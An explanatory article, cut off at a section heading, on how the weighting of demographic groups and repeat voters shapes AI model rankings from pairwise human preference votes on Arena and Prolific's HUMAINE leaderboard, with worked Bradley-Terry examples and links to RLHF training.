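# How the weights given to demographic groups decide which AI model wins a pooled human preference vote

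## Pairwise votes, demographic groups and pooled rankings

Developers and researchers often compare AI models by asking people which answers they prefer. In a pairwise vote, a person reads two answers to the same request, each from a different model, and judges one better or calls a tie. Many votes can be pooled to rank the models or to train a new one. If demographic groups, such as age bands or supporters of different parties, prefer different models, the winner can depend on how much each group counts.

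In an invented example, 1,000 votes compare models A and B, with no ties. Younger people are more likely than older people to vote and to prefer A.

| Age group | Votes cast | Votes for A | A's win rate | Share of adult population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 800 | 480 | 60% | 30% |
| 35 and over | 200 | 70 | 35% | 70% |

If every vote counts equally, A wins with 550 votes out of 1,000, or 55%. If each age group counts by its share of the population, A's win rate is 0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 35% = 42.5%, and B wins. Both calculations use the same votes, and both are correct. The first measures the preferences of the people who voted, while the second estimates what all adults would prefer, assuming the 200 older voters resemble the older people who didn't vote.

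Real groups do split this way. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, found that Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall.

### How people cast a vote

The best-known collector of pairwise votes is Arena, a public website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was first called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. Arena said that month that it had more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that every major AI lab uses the leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluations had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

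A visitor to the site types a request, and two models answer it side by side with their names hidden. The visitor picks the better answer, calls a tie, or marks both as bad. The names appear only after the visitor votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the official ranking only if the voter could not see the names when casting it.

The visitor can then continue the same conversation. The site draws two new models and gives them the winning answer as context, and the visitor votes again. LMArena (2025) released 140,000 votes from the spring and summer of 2025 and reported that about 70% were the first in their session and that the longest session had 118 votes. Every one of those votes enters the ranking, and the FAQ invites people to vote as often as they like. Counting every vote equally therefore weights people by how often they vote, even if nobody chose that weighting.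 Someone who votes a hundred times has roughly a hundred times the influence of someone who votes once.

### From votes to scores

Raw win rates make a poor ranking once there are dozens of models, because a model that has mostly met weak opponents will look strong. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each AI model i a single strength score, s_i, and predicts votes from the difference between scores:

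P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(-(s_i - s_j)))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote between them. If model X leads model Y by 0.4, the formula gives X a win rate of 1/(1 + exp(-0.4)), about 60%. If Y leads Z by another 0.4, then X leads Z by 0.8 and should win about 69% of votes between them, even if no voter has compared the two. The method can therefore rank models that have been compared with different opponents.

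A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. With only two models, the difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds. In the invented case, A leads B by 0.20 on the raw votes and trails by 0.30 on the reweighted ones. The formula is the same both times and has no term for the voter, so the scores depend on the mix of people whose votes are counted. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Arena handles ties: it counts a win as two wins, and a tie as one win and one loss.

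Arena rescales the scores before publishing them, so that a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. A's lead of 0.20 would be 35 points on this scale. Leads at the top are often much smaller. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly round-up from a Chinese technology outlet, lists the top two models in the overall ranking for the week to September 6, 2026 at 1507 and 1505 points, with margins of error of 5 and 4. A two-point lead gives the higher-ranked model a predicted win rate of 50.3%.

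When the top models are nearly tied, small changes in the data can decide first place. Huang and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the top model on Chatbot Arena. They searched for the votes whose removal would affect the ranking most, so the figure overstates the effect of losing votes at random. Changing a group's weight doesn't single out votes in this way, but it alters the influence of every vote the group has cast.

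Neither the reweighting step nor the "rank spread" in Arena's method corrects for who votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the reweighting step, which keeps the scores unbiased when the site shows some models more often than others. It does not change the mix of voters. The rank spread, printed beside each rank, gives the best and worst positions consistent with the statistical uncertainty in the scores. More votes from the same mix of people would narrow the spread but leave the balance between groups unchanged.

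### What one score per model leaves out

Even a perfectly estimated score discards information about who agrees with whom. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with six models, a to f, and two imaginary populations. In the first population, 60% of people rank the models from a down to f and the other 40% hold the reverse order. The second has ten equal groups with ten different orders, chosen so that every pairing splits 60 to 40 in favour of the model earlier in the alphabet, as it does in the first. Both populations therefore produce the same votes and the same Bradley-Terry ranking, from a down to f.

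Suppose people try only the top three models, a, b and c. In the population with ten groups, everyone's favourite is one of these three. In the divided population, these are the three models that 40% of people like least. The pairwise totals aren't enough to tell the two populations apart. That requires either several votes from each person or a record of which group each voter belongs to.

A single score for each model also cannot represent circular preferences, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found such preferences in comparisons of language models. Pooling alone can produce them when each group ranks the models consistently but the groups' rankings differ.

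### The same votes as training data

Votes that rank finished models can also shape later ones. Arena says in *How It Works* that it shares some of its visitors' feedback with developers to help them build better models. Developers also pay raters to compare answers for this purpose. Leaderboards and training both use pairwise votes, but in training the votes usually compare two candidate answers to one prompt, while a leaderboard compares two models across many prompts.

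Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the votes to train a language model in two stages. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version. The developer first fits a reward model, a program that gives any answer a numerical score, using the Bradley-Terry formula with answers in place of AI models. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards, subtracting a penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(β × reward) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where a larger β makes training favour high-reward answers more strongly. This can magnify a narrow majority. If 55% of raters prefer one of two answers, that answer has a reward lead of 0.20. If the model initially gave both answers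 equally often and β is 10, the trained model gives the preferred answer about 88% of the time.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is meant to achieve the same result without a separate reward model. It uses the relationship above in reverse, calculating the reward from the change in probability. If training multiplies an answer's probability by exp(β × reward), then the reward equals 1/β times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. Subtracting one answer's reward from another's removes the constant, so the developer can put the difference straight into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust the language model itself until its probabilities fit the votes. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline.

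Halpern and colleagues observe that fitting one reward to everybody's votes treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. When raters really do disagree, fitting one reward amounts to applying a voting rule. With unlimited data and no restrictions on the reward, that rule is the Borda count, which ranks answers by how often each would beat a randomly drawn alternative. It tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others dislike. Because an answer's chance of winning is an average over raters, it depends on which raters the developer recruited and how many comparisons each supplied.

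### Strata, weights and target populations

A stratum, or group, is a part of the population that shares a recorded attribute, such as an age band, ethnicity, political affiliation, country or language. A group weight is a stratum's share of influence on the pooled result, and the weights add up to 1. The target population is the set of people whose preferences the result should reflect, such as the adults of one country or the users of one product.

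A raw tally always weights demographic groups by turnout. In the invented case, people under 35 had a weight of 0.80 in the raw tally and 0.30 after reweighting to match the country's adults. But strata overlap, since each person has an age, an ethnicity and a political affiliation, and weights that match a population on age may still not match it on political affiliation.

Reweighting a demographic group requires knowing which voters belong to it, and public vote data rarely include that information. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* that the votes Arena releases include the time, language and type of task, but nothing that identifies the voter. Language is the closest available substitute for a demographic label. The 2025 release covers more than 100 languages, with slightly over half of the recent votes in English. The label is loose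 because it describes the prompt, so a programmer in Warsaw who writes in English is counted under English. Even so, when Moondra and colleagues fitted separate rankings to single language families, they found that the top five models in the overall ranking were, on average, between 5 and 14 places away from their overall rank. Some of that movement is probably chance, since the smaller families supply few votes.

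The French government runs its own arena, and *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the project, warns that the user population and self-selection influence the arena's Bradley-Terry ranking. Scale AI, which supplies training data, went further in 2025 with SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard for which it verifies each voter's country, education, profession, language and age.

Two research datasets are more useful for studying weights because they record people's demographics as well as their preferences. HUMAINE, the project behind the age split in Petrova and colleagues' results, recorded the age, ethnicity and politics of voters in the United States and Britain. PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on model answers, includes similar details about its raters, which *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) calls unusual among preference datasets.

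Good records of this kind make it possible to work out how far the weights must move before a different model wins, and whether real groups differ enough for that to happen. Collecting more votes will not settle what the weights should be, because that depends on whom a ranking or a trained model is for.

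## How a change of group weights changes the winner

In the hypothetical vote between models A and B, A won when every vote counted equally but lost when each age group was weighted by its share of the population. A short calculation gives the exact weight at which the winner changes.

### The pooled margin and the switching weight

A group's margin is the share of its votes that A wins minus the share that B wins. People under 35 split 60% to 40% for A, a margin of +0.20. Older people split 35% to 65%, a margin of -0.30. If M_k is the margin in group k and w_k is that group's weight, the pooled margin is

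M(w) = w_1 × M_1 + w_2 × M_2 + ... + w_K × M_K

and A wins when it is above zero. The raw tally gave younger people a weight of 0.80, so the pooled margin was 0.80 × 0.20 - 0.20 × 0.30 = +0.10. With population weights it was 0.30 × 0.20 - 0.70 × 0.30 = -0.15. Khalaf and colleagues use the same formula to pool English and Spanish speakers, with a weight of α on the English margins and 1 - α on the Spanish ones.

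Now suppose there are two groups, and A leads by a among its supporters' group and trails by b in the other. If the group that prefers A has weight w, the pooled margin is w × a - (1 - w) × b. The two models tie when this equals zero, which happens at

w* = b / (a + b)

This is the switching weight. With a = 0.20 and b = 0.10, it is 0.10/0.30, so A wins if the group that prefers it has more than a third of the weight. In the age example, the switching weight is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. Younger people's weight was above this in the raw tally, at 0.80, but below it under the population weights, at 0.30.

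A group with a lopsided preference needs less weight to decide the winner than a group that is nearly split. A margin of 0.20 means that 60 people in 100 chose A, but it doesn't measure how strongly they preferred it.

By the same formula, moving a share d of the total weight from group j to group k changes the pooled margin by d × (M_k - M_j). This change depends only on the difference between the two groups' margins, so if A's margin rises by the same amount in every group, A's lead grows but the effect of moving weight stays the same. Dividing the current lead by the difference between the two groups' margins gives the share of weight that must move before the winner changes.

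A margin is what remains after opposing votes cancel, and most votes on a real leaderboard cancel. Moondra and colleagues found that roughly 70% of the decisive votes in Arena's 2025 release were offset by an opposing vote on the same pair of models, leaving an average margin of around 0.3. They attribute much of the cancelling to language groups with conflicting tastes. The cancelling alone can't establish that, because an overall 60-40 split cancels 80% of the votes whether two groups oppose each other or every group splits 60-40.

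The accuracy of the switching weight also depends on the accuracy of the margins used to calculate it. With 400 votes from each group, each margin has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.10. In the example with a = 0.20 and b = 0.10, the true value of b could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.20. Even if a is exactly right, the switching weight could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

### Three models, three age groups, three winners

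With more than two models, a change of weights can affect more than the order of the top two. In another invented example, people in three age groups compare models A, B and C. Each figure below is a model's average win rate, the mean of its win rates against the other two models.

| Age group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-34 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 35-54 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 55+ | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

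Each age group has a different favourite. Suppose 60% of the votes came from the youngest group, 30% from the middle one and 10% from the oldest. A's pooled figure is then 0.60 × 0.62 + 0.30 × 0.48 + 0.10 × 0.38. The next table gives this sum and the other eight, with weights listed from youngest to oldest.

| Weights | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 (votes cast) | 0.372 + 0.144 + 0.038 = 0.554 | 0.288 + 0.165 + 0.050 = 0.503 | 0.240 + 0.141 + 0.062 = 0.443 | A |
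| One third each (equal groups) | (0.62 + 0.48 + 0.38)/3 = 0.493 | (0.48 + 0.55 + 0.50)/3 = 0.510 | (0.40 + 0.47 + 0.62)/3 = 0.497 | B |
| 0.25, 0.30, 0.45 (an older population) | 0.155 + 0.144 + 0.171 = 0.470 | 0.120 + 0.165 + 0.225 = 0.510 | 0.100 + 0.141 + 0.279 = 0.520 | C |

B's score barely changes, from 0.503 to 0.510. It wins under equal weights because it does fairly well with every age group, while A and C each do badly with one end of the age range. It loses to C in the older population because C's score rises above it.

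B wins only within a narrow range of weights. If the middle group's weight stays at 0.30 and the youngest group has weight y, the oldest has 0.70 - y. The scores are then 0.410 + 0.24y for A, 0.515 - 0.02y for B and 0.575 - 0.22y for C. C wins if y is below 0.30, B wins between 0.30 and about 0.40, and A wins above that. If a leaderboard raised the youngest group's weight from 0.28 to 0.42, the winner would change from C to B and then to A, and each of those weightings could describe a real country or a real set of users.

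### When no weights can change the result

A weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers that go into it, so if model A beats model B in every group, A also beats B in the pooled result, whatever the weights. A model that beats every other model in head-to-head votes is called a Condorcet winner. If A beats every rival in every group, it is the Condorcet winner under any weights, and Khalaf and colleagues call it a robust Condorcet winner. Their definition also allows ties.

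A model that beats every other model in every group wins under any set of weights, and anyone with the group margins can check for this without choosing weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads the HUMAINE results overall, but Petrova and colleagues found Magistral Medium ahead of it among Americans aged 18 to 34, so enough weight on that group would put Magistral Medium ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the pooled vote.

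The guarantee covers only the groups in the analysis. A model can lead in every age band and still trail among supporters of one party, because each age band includes supporters of several parties. In that case, reweighting by age would not change the winner, but reweighting by party might.

It also covers only head-to-head results. Leaderboards usually rank models by a score built from many pairings, and a model that beats every rival may not have the best score. Suppose that in group 1, A beats both B and C by 51% to 49%, while B beats C by 90% to 10%. In group 2, A beats both rivals by 90% to 10%, and B and C tie. In group 1, B's average win rate is 69.5% and A's is 51%. Once group 1 has more than about 76% of the weight, B has the highest pooled average and ranks first, even though both groups prefer A to B.

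When groups disagree, weights can also decide whether any model beats all the others. In Khalaf and colleagues' example, one model beats both rivals as long as English speakers have more than half the weight. Below that, the pooled votes form a cycle in which each model loses to one of the others.

### Why close races are fragile

The smaller the lead, the less weight has to move to change the winner. In the week to November 22, 2026, IT之家 listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on Arena's overall ranking with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1520. Their margins of error were 10 and 5 points, so the order was uncertain even before any reweighting. A 7-point lead gives a predicted win rate of 51.0%, or a margin of 0.02. If two groups' margins on this pair differed by 0.30, moving about 7% of the total weight from one group to the other could reverse the order. If they differed by 0.10,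 20% of the weight would have to move. Outsiders can't work out the real figure for age or political groups from Arena's public votes.

Huang and colleagues measured how small such leads can be by dropping votes from the data. Their main dataset contained 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena. Testing every possible subset of votes would take far too long, so they fitted the Bradley-Terry model once and estimated how much removing each vote would change the gap between two models. They then removed the votes that did most to keep the higher-ranked model ahead and refitted the model to confirm that the order had changed.

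Removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, made the two GPT-4 versions at the top of the ranking swap places. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a far weaker model. One voter had asked how to package Python code, and the other had asked for C++ projects for a student's CV.

Huang and colleagues ran the same check on other collections of human votes:

| Dataset | Votes | Removals that changed the leader | Share of votes |
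|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

MT-bench was by far the most robust of the five. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because it uses 80 prepared questions and expert raters, most of them graduate students, while the other four use whatever requests and votes the public submits. MT-bench also compares only six models, which could be another reason.

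The size of the lead explains much of the fragility. When Huang and colleagues deleted every vote involving the runner-up on Chatbot Arena, leaving the leader with a more distant rival, changing first place took 38 removals. When they deleted the second- to fifth-placed models, it took 63. When they instead removed a random 1% of the votes (about 575), the original leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In each of the other datasets, the original leader stayed first in every trial.

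Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) later searched the same Chatbot Arena votes with a different method in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*. They changed the leader by removing five votes, reversing three or adding nine. The two studies can report different counts for the same data because neither search is certain to find the smallest possible set of votes. A stricter test, which required the new leader to finish ahead by more than the margins of error, took 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets. It is therefore harder, but still possible, to change the leader on a leaderboard that treats models with overlapping margins of error as tied.

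A change of group weights multiplies all of a group's votes by the same factor, which is the group's new weight divided by its share of the votes. In the age example, each younger person's vote falls to 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 of a vote, and each older person's rises to 0.70/0.20 = 3.5 votes. This is a far larger change than dropping two votes out of 57,477, but it doesn't affect the result if the two age groups have the same margin. The vote-dropping studies show that very few votes can decide first place. Whether demographic weights would change the winner depends on whether the groups disagree about the top models.

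### The weights hidden in an unweighted ranking

An unweighted ranking still weights each group by its share of the votes, as the raw tally of younger and older voters showed. Khalaf and colleagues point out that a leaderboard's single score also determines how much each kind of task counts.

Suppose 500 programmers each vote eight times and 500 teachers each vote twice. The programmers supply 4,000 of the 5,000 votes and have a weight of 0.80, although the two groups are the same size. Because Arena's released data don't identify voters, Moondra and colleagues treat each vote as coming from a separate user. Paid surveys can also count some people more than once, though on a smaller scale. In HUMAINE, a Hispanic Democrat aged 18 to 34 could take part three times, once for each of those three groups, and could return for later rounds.

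Who turns out to vote matters as much as repeat voting. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 by the subject of the request. About 30% concerned software development and AI, which they read as a sign that programmers and people who work in AI are overrepresented. Rankings differed greatly by subject. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics. With more votes from accountants and fewer from web developers, the overall leaders might have been quite different.

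That last step is an inference, because Jung and colleagues knew the subjects of the requests but not the voters' occupations. They warn that on political and historical disputes, where voters' values shape their choices, a change in who votes could directly change the ranking. They could not test this with their data. They did find that many votes carry little information. More than 1,000 requests were only a greeting, and voters still picked a winner 79% of the time. An unweighted ranking counts those votes as much as any others.

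Discarding ties can also shift the weights slightly. In HUMAINE, people aged 55 and over called a tie in 12.5% of comparisons, against 9.7% for those aged 18 to 34. Discarding ties therefore removes a larger share of the older group's votes and reduces its weight relative to the younger group by about 3%.

The least visible group weights come from the choice of which models to compare. Arena may show new and leading models more often. Moondra and colleagues give the formula for the reweighting step that corrects for this, which divides each vote by the share of all votes that went to that pair of models. A vote on a pair with 1% of the votes then counts ten times as much as a vote on a pair with 10%. The mix of voters can still differ from pair to pair. If enthusiasts try a new model in its first week, they have most of the weight in that model's comparisons and less in those of other models.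 The correction can also increase the imbalance between groups, because it gives extra weight to people who voted on rarely shown pairs.

HUMAINE also showed different pairs of models to different groups, this time by design. It ran a separate tournament for each of 22 demographic groups, and in each one an algorithm picked the pairs whose outcome was hardest to predict. Petrova and colleagues account for this by estimating how each group's preferences differ from the average. An analyst who only added up the wins would be comparing models that different voters had judged.

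### Simpson's paradox

When the mix of voters differs from one comparison to another, pooling can reverse a preference that every group shares, which is known as Simpson's paradox. According to *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021), Blyth named it in 1972 after Edward Simpson, who had examined the problem in 1951.

In this invented case, people compare A and B separately with an older model, R. Nobody compares A with B directly.

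| Age group | A's wins against R | B's wins against R |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 90 of 100 (90%) | 720 of 900 (80%) |
| Older | 360 of 900 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| All votes | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 750 of 1,000 (75%) |

A does better than B against R in both age groups, by 10 percentage points each time. But B is 30 points ahead in the pooled votes, because most of the votes on B came from younger people, who like both new models, while most of the votes on A came from older people, who prefer R. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled votes would also mistakenly rank B above A, because it would use only the pooled results, in which B beat R and A did not.

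Using the same group weights for both models solves the problem. If the groups count equally, A scores 65% and B scores 55%. A also leads by 10 points under any other shared weights, so nobody has to decide which weights are right.

The earlier examples have no such remedy, because the groups in them actually prefer different models, and any set of weights favors some groups' preferences over others'. Moondra and colleagues mention Simpson's paradox when they discuss Arena's language groups, but their main finding is that the groups rank the models differently. A leaderboard can have both problems, and balancing the mix of voters in each comparison would remove the paradox but not the disagreement between groups.

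A single head-to-head vote can't produce Simpson's paradox. The same people judge both models, so the pooled margin is a weighted average of the group margins. The paradox requires at least two comparisons with different mixes of voters, which any large leaderboard has.

### Averaging win rates and averaging strengths

Two analysts can use the same votes, groups and weights and still name different winners if one averages the groups' win rates and the other fits a Bradley-Terry model to each group and averages the strength scores. With only two AI models, the difference in strength is again the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, that one beats the other.

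Suppose 40% of people belong to a group in which model A beats model B in 95% of votes, and the other 60% belong to a group in which A wins 18% of votes.

- The mean win rate is 0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 18% = 48.8%, and B wins.
- The log-odds are ln(0.95/0.05) = +2.94 and ln(0.18/0.82) = -1.52. Their mean is 0.40 × 2.94 - 0.60 × 1.52 = +0.27, and A wins.

A strength difference of +0.27 corresponds to a predicted win rate of about 57%, eight points above the share of votes A would actually receive.

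The mean win rate measures how often A would win if people voted in proportion to the weights. The mean log-odds measures the average gap in strength between the two models, on a scale that stretches near 0% and 100%. A rise from 95% to 99% is as large on that scale as a rise from 50% to 84%. Averaging log-odds therefore gives extra influence to groups that are close to unanimous. Those groups may not feel strongly, since people can agree almost completely about a difference they consider trivial.

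The weight at which the winner changes depends on whether win rates or strengths are averaged. With win rates, A's margin is +0.90 in the group that prefers it and -0.64 in the other, so A wins if the first group has more than 0.64/1.54 = 41.6% of the weight. With strengths, that group needs only more than 1.52/4.46 = 34%. At the 40% used in the example, A therefore wins when strengths are averaged and loses when win rates are.

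The gap almost disappears when the groups disagree less. If two equally weighted groups prefer A 60% and 45% of the time, the mean win rate is 52.5%, and the mean strength converts to a win rate of 52.6%. The two methods will usually give the same winner unless some group is nearly unanimous and the overall result is close.

In a related setting, *Better than Average* (Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed 296 evaluations of language-processing systems using means, medians and Bradley-Terry scores. The choice of method changed which system came out best in about 30% of the evaluations. The paper combined results across test items, not groups of people, so the 30% figure can't be applied to demographic weights.

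Whether an analyst averages win rates or strengths often depends on the order of the steps. An analyst who reweights the votes and then fits one statistical model to the votes between two rivals is averaging win rates, because the fitted score is the log-odds of the pooled win rate. Khalaf and colleagues average margins, which is equivalent. In HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues average strengths. They estimate how far a model's strength in each group departs from its overall strength, average those departures using census weights, and only then convert the result into an expected share of wins.

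## Reweighting votes to match a population: the HUMAINE leaderboard

Prolific, the company behind the HUMAINE leaderboard, recruits its own voters, so it knows their demographic groups and can weight the results to match census figures. HUMAINE therefore shows every step of demographic reweighting on real votes.

Prolific's main business is recruiting people for paid online studies, and Sinha (2025), writing for the company, counts frontier AI labs among its customers. Prolific therefore gains if developers decide that open voting sites like Arena are not good enough, although it does not sell a language model of its own and VentureBeat has called HUMAINE vendor-neutral.

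### Who voted, and on what

For the published study, Petrova and colleagues at Prolific recruited 23,404 participants to compare 28 models, aiming to fill 22 strata.

| Attribute | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18-34, 35-54, 55+ | 18-34, 35-54, 55+ |
| Ethnicity | White, African American, Hispanic, Asian | White, Black, Asian, Other |
| Politics | Democrat, Republican, Independent | Conservative, Labour, Liberal Democrat, Green, Reform UK |

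The HUMAINE researchers aimed for samples of similar size in every stratum, and each got between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. Supporters of a small party therefore have about as many votes as supporters of a large one. This helps in studying the small group's preferences, but it means the raw tally doesn't reflect either country's population.

Participants earned £9 an hour, and a typical session took about 15 minutes. Each person picked a topic and typed messages into a single box, and two unnamed models answered every message side by side. Participants could vote only after three turns, and the median conversation had six. Both models received identical messages, so neither had an easier conversation, but a follow-up question prompted by one model's answer also went to the other, where it may have fitted less well. Another AI model checked for lazy or repetitive messages, and participants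 who received three warnings were removed from the study. This happened to fewer than 1.6% of participants.

At the end, each person answered five questions, choosing one model or a tie each time. Four covered task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the conversation flowed, and trust, ethics and safety. The fifth asked for an overall winner, and the main ranking uses those answers. The four narrower questions came from a pilot in which 514 Americans rated models on 30 qualities. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a progress report on data up to June 2026, reports that a single underlying factor accounted for 65% of the variation across the five answers, so people mostly seem to form one overall impression and repeat it in each answer.

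TrueSkill, an algorithm built to rank game players, picked closely matched models for each group to compare. It keeps a running estimate of each model's skill and of how uncertain that estimate is. Analysts learn more from a vote between close rivals than from one whose outcome is easy to predict.

HUMAINE's conversations were very different from Arena's. About 71.5% were requests for information and 2.4% were for technical help, whereas Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of Arena's votes concerned software and AI. Census weights can't correct this difference, because they match the voters to a country's adults but don't match the topics to what those adults use AI for at work.

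### The strength of a model for one voter

Petrova and colleagues start from a Bradley-Terry model and let a model's strength depend on who is voting. Each AI model i has a baseline strength, s_i. It also has an adjustment for each demographic group, which is positive if the group likes the model more than average and negative if it likes it less. For a given voter, the adjustments for that person's age, ethnicity and politics add up to a total, u_i. Model i's lead over model j for that voter is

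L = (s_i - s_j) + (1/√3) × (u_i - u_j)

If the three adjustments are independent and equally variable, their sum has a standard deviation √3 times that of each one. The factor 1/√3, about 0.577, cancels this increase. If a participant's ethnicity or politics is missing, the model sets the adjustment for that attribute to zero. If a participant belongs to two groups on one attribute, the model averages the two adjustments.

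The lead then gives the chance of each outcome. The ordinary Bradley-Terry formula has no room for ties, so Petrova and colleagues use an extension known as the Bradley-Terry-Davidson model:

P(i wins) = exp(L)/Z, P(tie) = ν/Z, P(j wins) = exp(-L)/Z

Z is the sum of the three numerators, so the probabilities add up to 1, and ν measures how readily people call a tie. The model estimates a separate ν for each of the five questions. With ties left out, the odds that i beats j are exp(2L), so a lead of 0.1 on this scale is equivalent to a lead of 0.2 on the scale used for Arena's votes.

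Suppose a 25-year-old American Democrat compares models A and B. A's baseline is 0.10 higher. The voter's three adjustments total +0.22 for A and -0.07 for B, a difference of 0.29, which shrinks to 0.167 after scaling and brings A's lead to 0.267. If ν is 0.22, the formulas give A a 57% chance of winning, B 33%, and a tie 10%. The baselines alone would give 50%, 41% and 10% after rounding, so this voter's demographics raise A's chance of winning by about seven percentage points.

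The adjustments can't be observed directly, so they are estimated jointly with the baselines to explain all the votes. The overlap between strata makes it possible to separate the effect of one trait from that of another. If young people favour A whatever their party, while Democrats over 55 don't, the pattern is due to age rather than politics.

### Partial pooling

The votes are split among 28 models and 22 strata, so each model has few votes in any one stratum. In a stratum with 1,848 comparisons, each model appears in 132 on average, since each comparison involves two models. In the largest stratum, the average is 188. A raw win rate based on that many votes has a margin of error of seven to nine percentage points, which is enough for chance to move closely matched models far up or down a ranking.

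Partial pooling deals with this by drawing each group's estimate towards the overall average, and drawing it further when the group has fewer votes. In the simplest version, the share of a group's observed difference that survives is

τ²/(τ² + e²)

where τ is how much groups typically differ and e is the standard error of this group's figure. Say groups typically differ by 5 percentage points, a model wins 50% of votes overall, and one group gives it 62%. If that group cast 100 votes, the standard error is also 5 points, half of the difference survives, and the estimate is 56%. With 1,600 votes the standard error falls to 1.25 points and the estimate is 61.3%.

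HUMAINE applies the same idea to strengths, and it estimates τ from the votes along with everything else. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, the September 2025 post that introduced the leaderboard, compares τ to a volume control. Each attribute has a separate τ for each question. If age groups disagree consistently across many models, the τ for age rises and all the age adjustments can be large. If ethnic groups show no clear pattern, their adjustments shrink towards zero.

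The starting assumption is that demographic differences are small, with an expected value for τ of 1/12, or about 0.08. Once scaled, an adjustment of that size shifts an even match by about two percentage points. Thousands of votes can override this assumption, but a handful can't. All the models also share one τ for each attribute, so if one model divides the generations much more sharply than the others do, the others' milder pattern will shrink its age adjustments. Partial pooling is therefore more likely to understate real disagreement between groups than to show disagreement that doesn't exist.

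### How far census weights can move a score

Petrova and colleagues post-stratify after the fit. They average each model's adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the population, then scale the average by 1/√3 and add it to the baseline. This gives each model a single population strength, which is an average of strengths rather than win rates.

To see what the weights do, it helps to know what the baseline already contains. Within each attribute, the method subtracts the plain average of a model's adjustments from every one of them, so they add up to zero. The size of the groups plays no part in that average. The baseline is therefore a model's strength when all the groups on an attribute count equally, and census weighting moves it away from that point. With K groups on an attribute, a census share c_g for group g and an adjustment u_g, each attribute changes the model's strength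 by

(1/√3) × sum over groups of (c_g - 1/K) × u_g

Subtracting an equal share, 1/K, from each group's census share doesn't change the total, because the adjustments add up to zero. A group's preferences therefore affect the outcome only to the extent that its census share differs from an equal share.

This has an odd consequence. Suppose age groups disagree sharply about a model, while ethnic groups hardly disagree at all.

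| Group | Adjustment | Census share | Equal share | (Census - equal) × adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-34 | +0.30 | 0.30 | 0.333 | -0.010 |
| 35-54 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 55+ | -0.30 | 0.38 | 0.333 | -0.014 |
| Largest ethnic group | +0.06 | 0.80 | 0.25 | +0.033 |
| Three smaller ethnic groups | -0.02 each | 0.20 in all | 0.75 in all | +0.011 |

Age contributes -0.024 (-0.014 after scaling), and ethnicity contributes +0.044 (+0.025 after scaling). The gap between the groups that like the model most and least is 0.60 for age and 0.08 for ethnicity, but ethnicity moves the model almost twice as far because census weighting changes the ethnic groups' weights much more. The largest ethnic group goes from a quarter of the weight to four-fifths, while the three age bands' weights barely change because each band is close to a third of adults.

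Real populations have roughly this shape. White people are a majority in both countries, and each of the three age bands holds about a third of adults. Party shares are harder to establish because neither country's census asks about party. They have to come from a source such as polls or election results, and party support can change a lot between censuses.

The last step turns population strengths into points. For each of the other 27 models, a model earns its predicted chance of winning a match plus half its chance of a tie. The maximum score is 27 and the average is 13.5. In the invented case, the +0.025 from ethnicity would add about 0.3 of a point if the model were nearly level with all its rivals, and less if it were not. That won't displace a clear leader, but it could easily swap two models with close scores.

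### The first results

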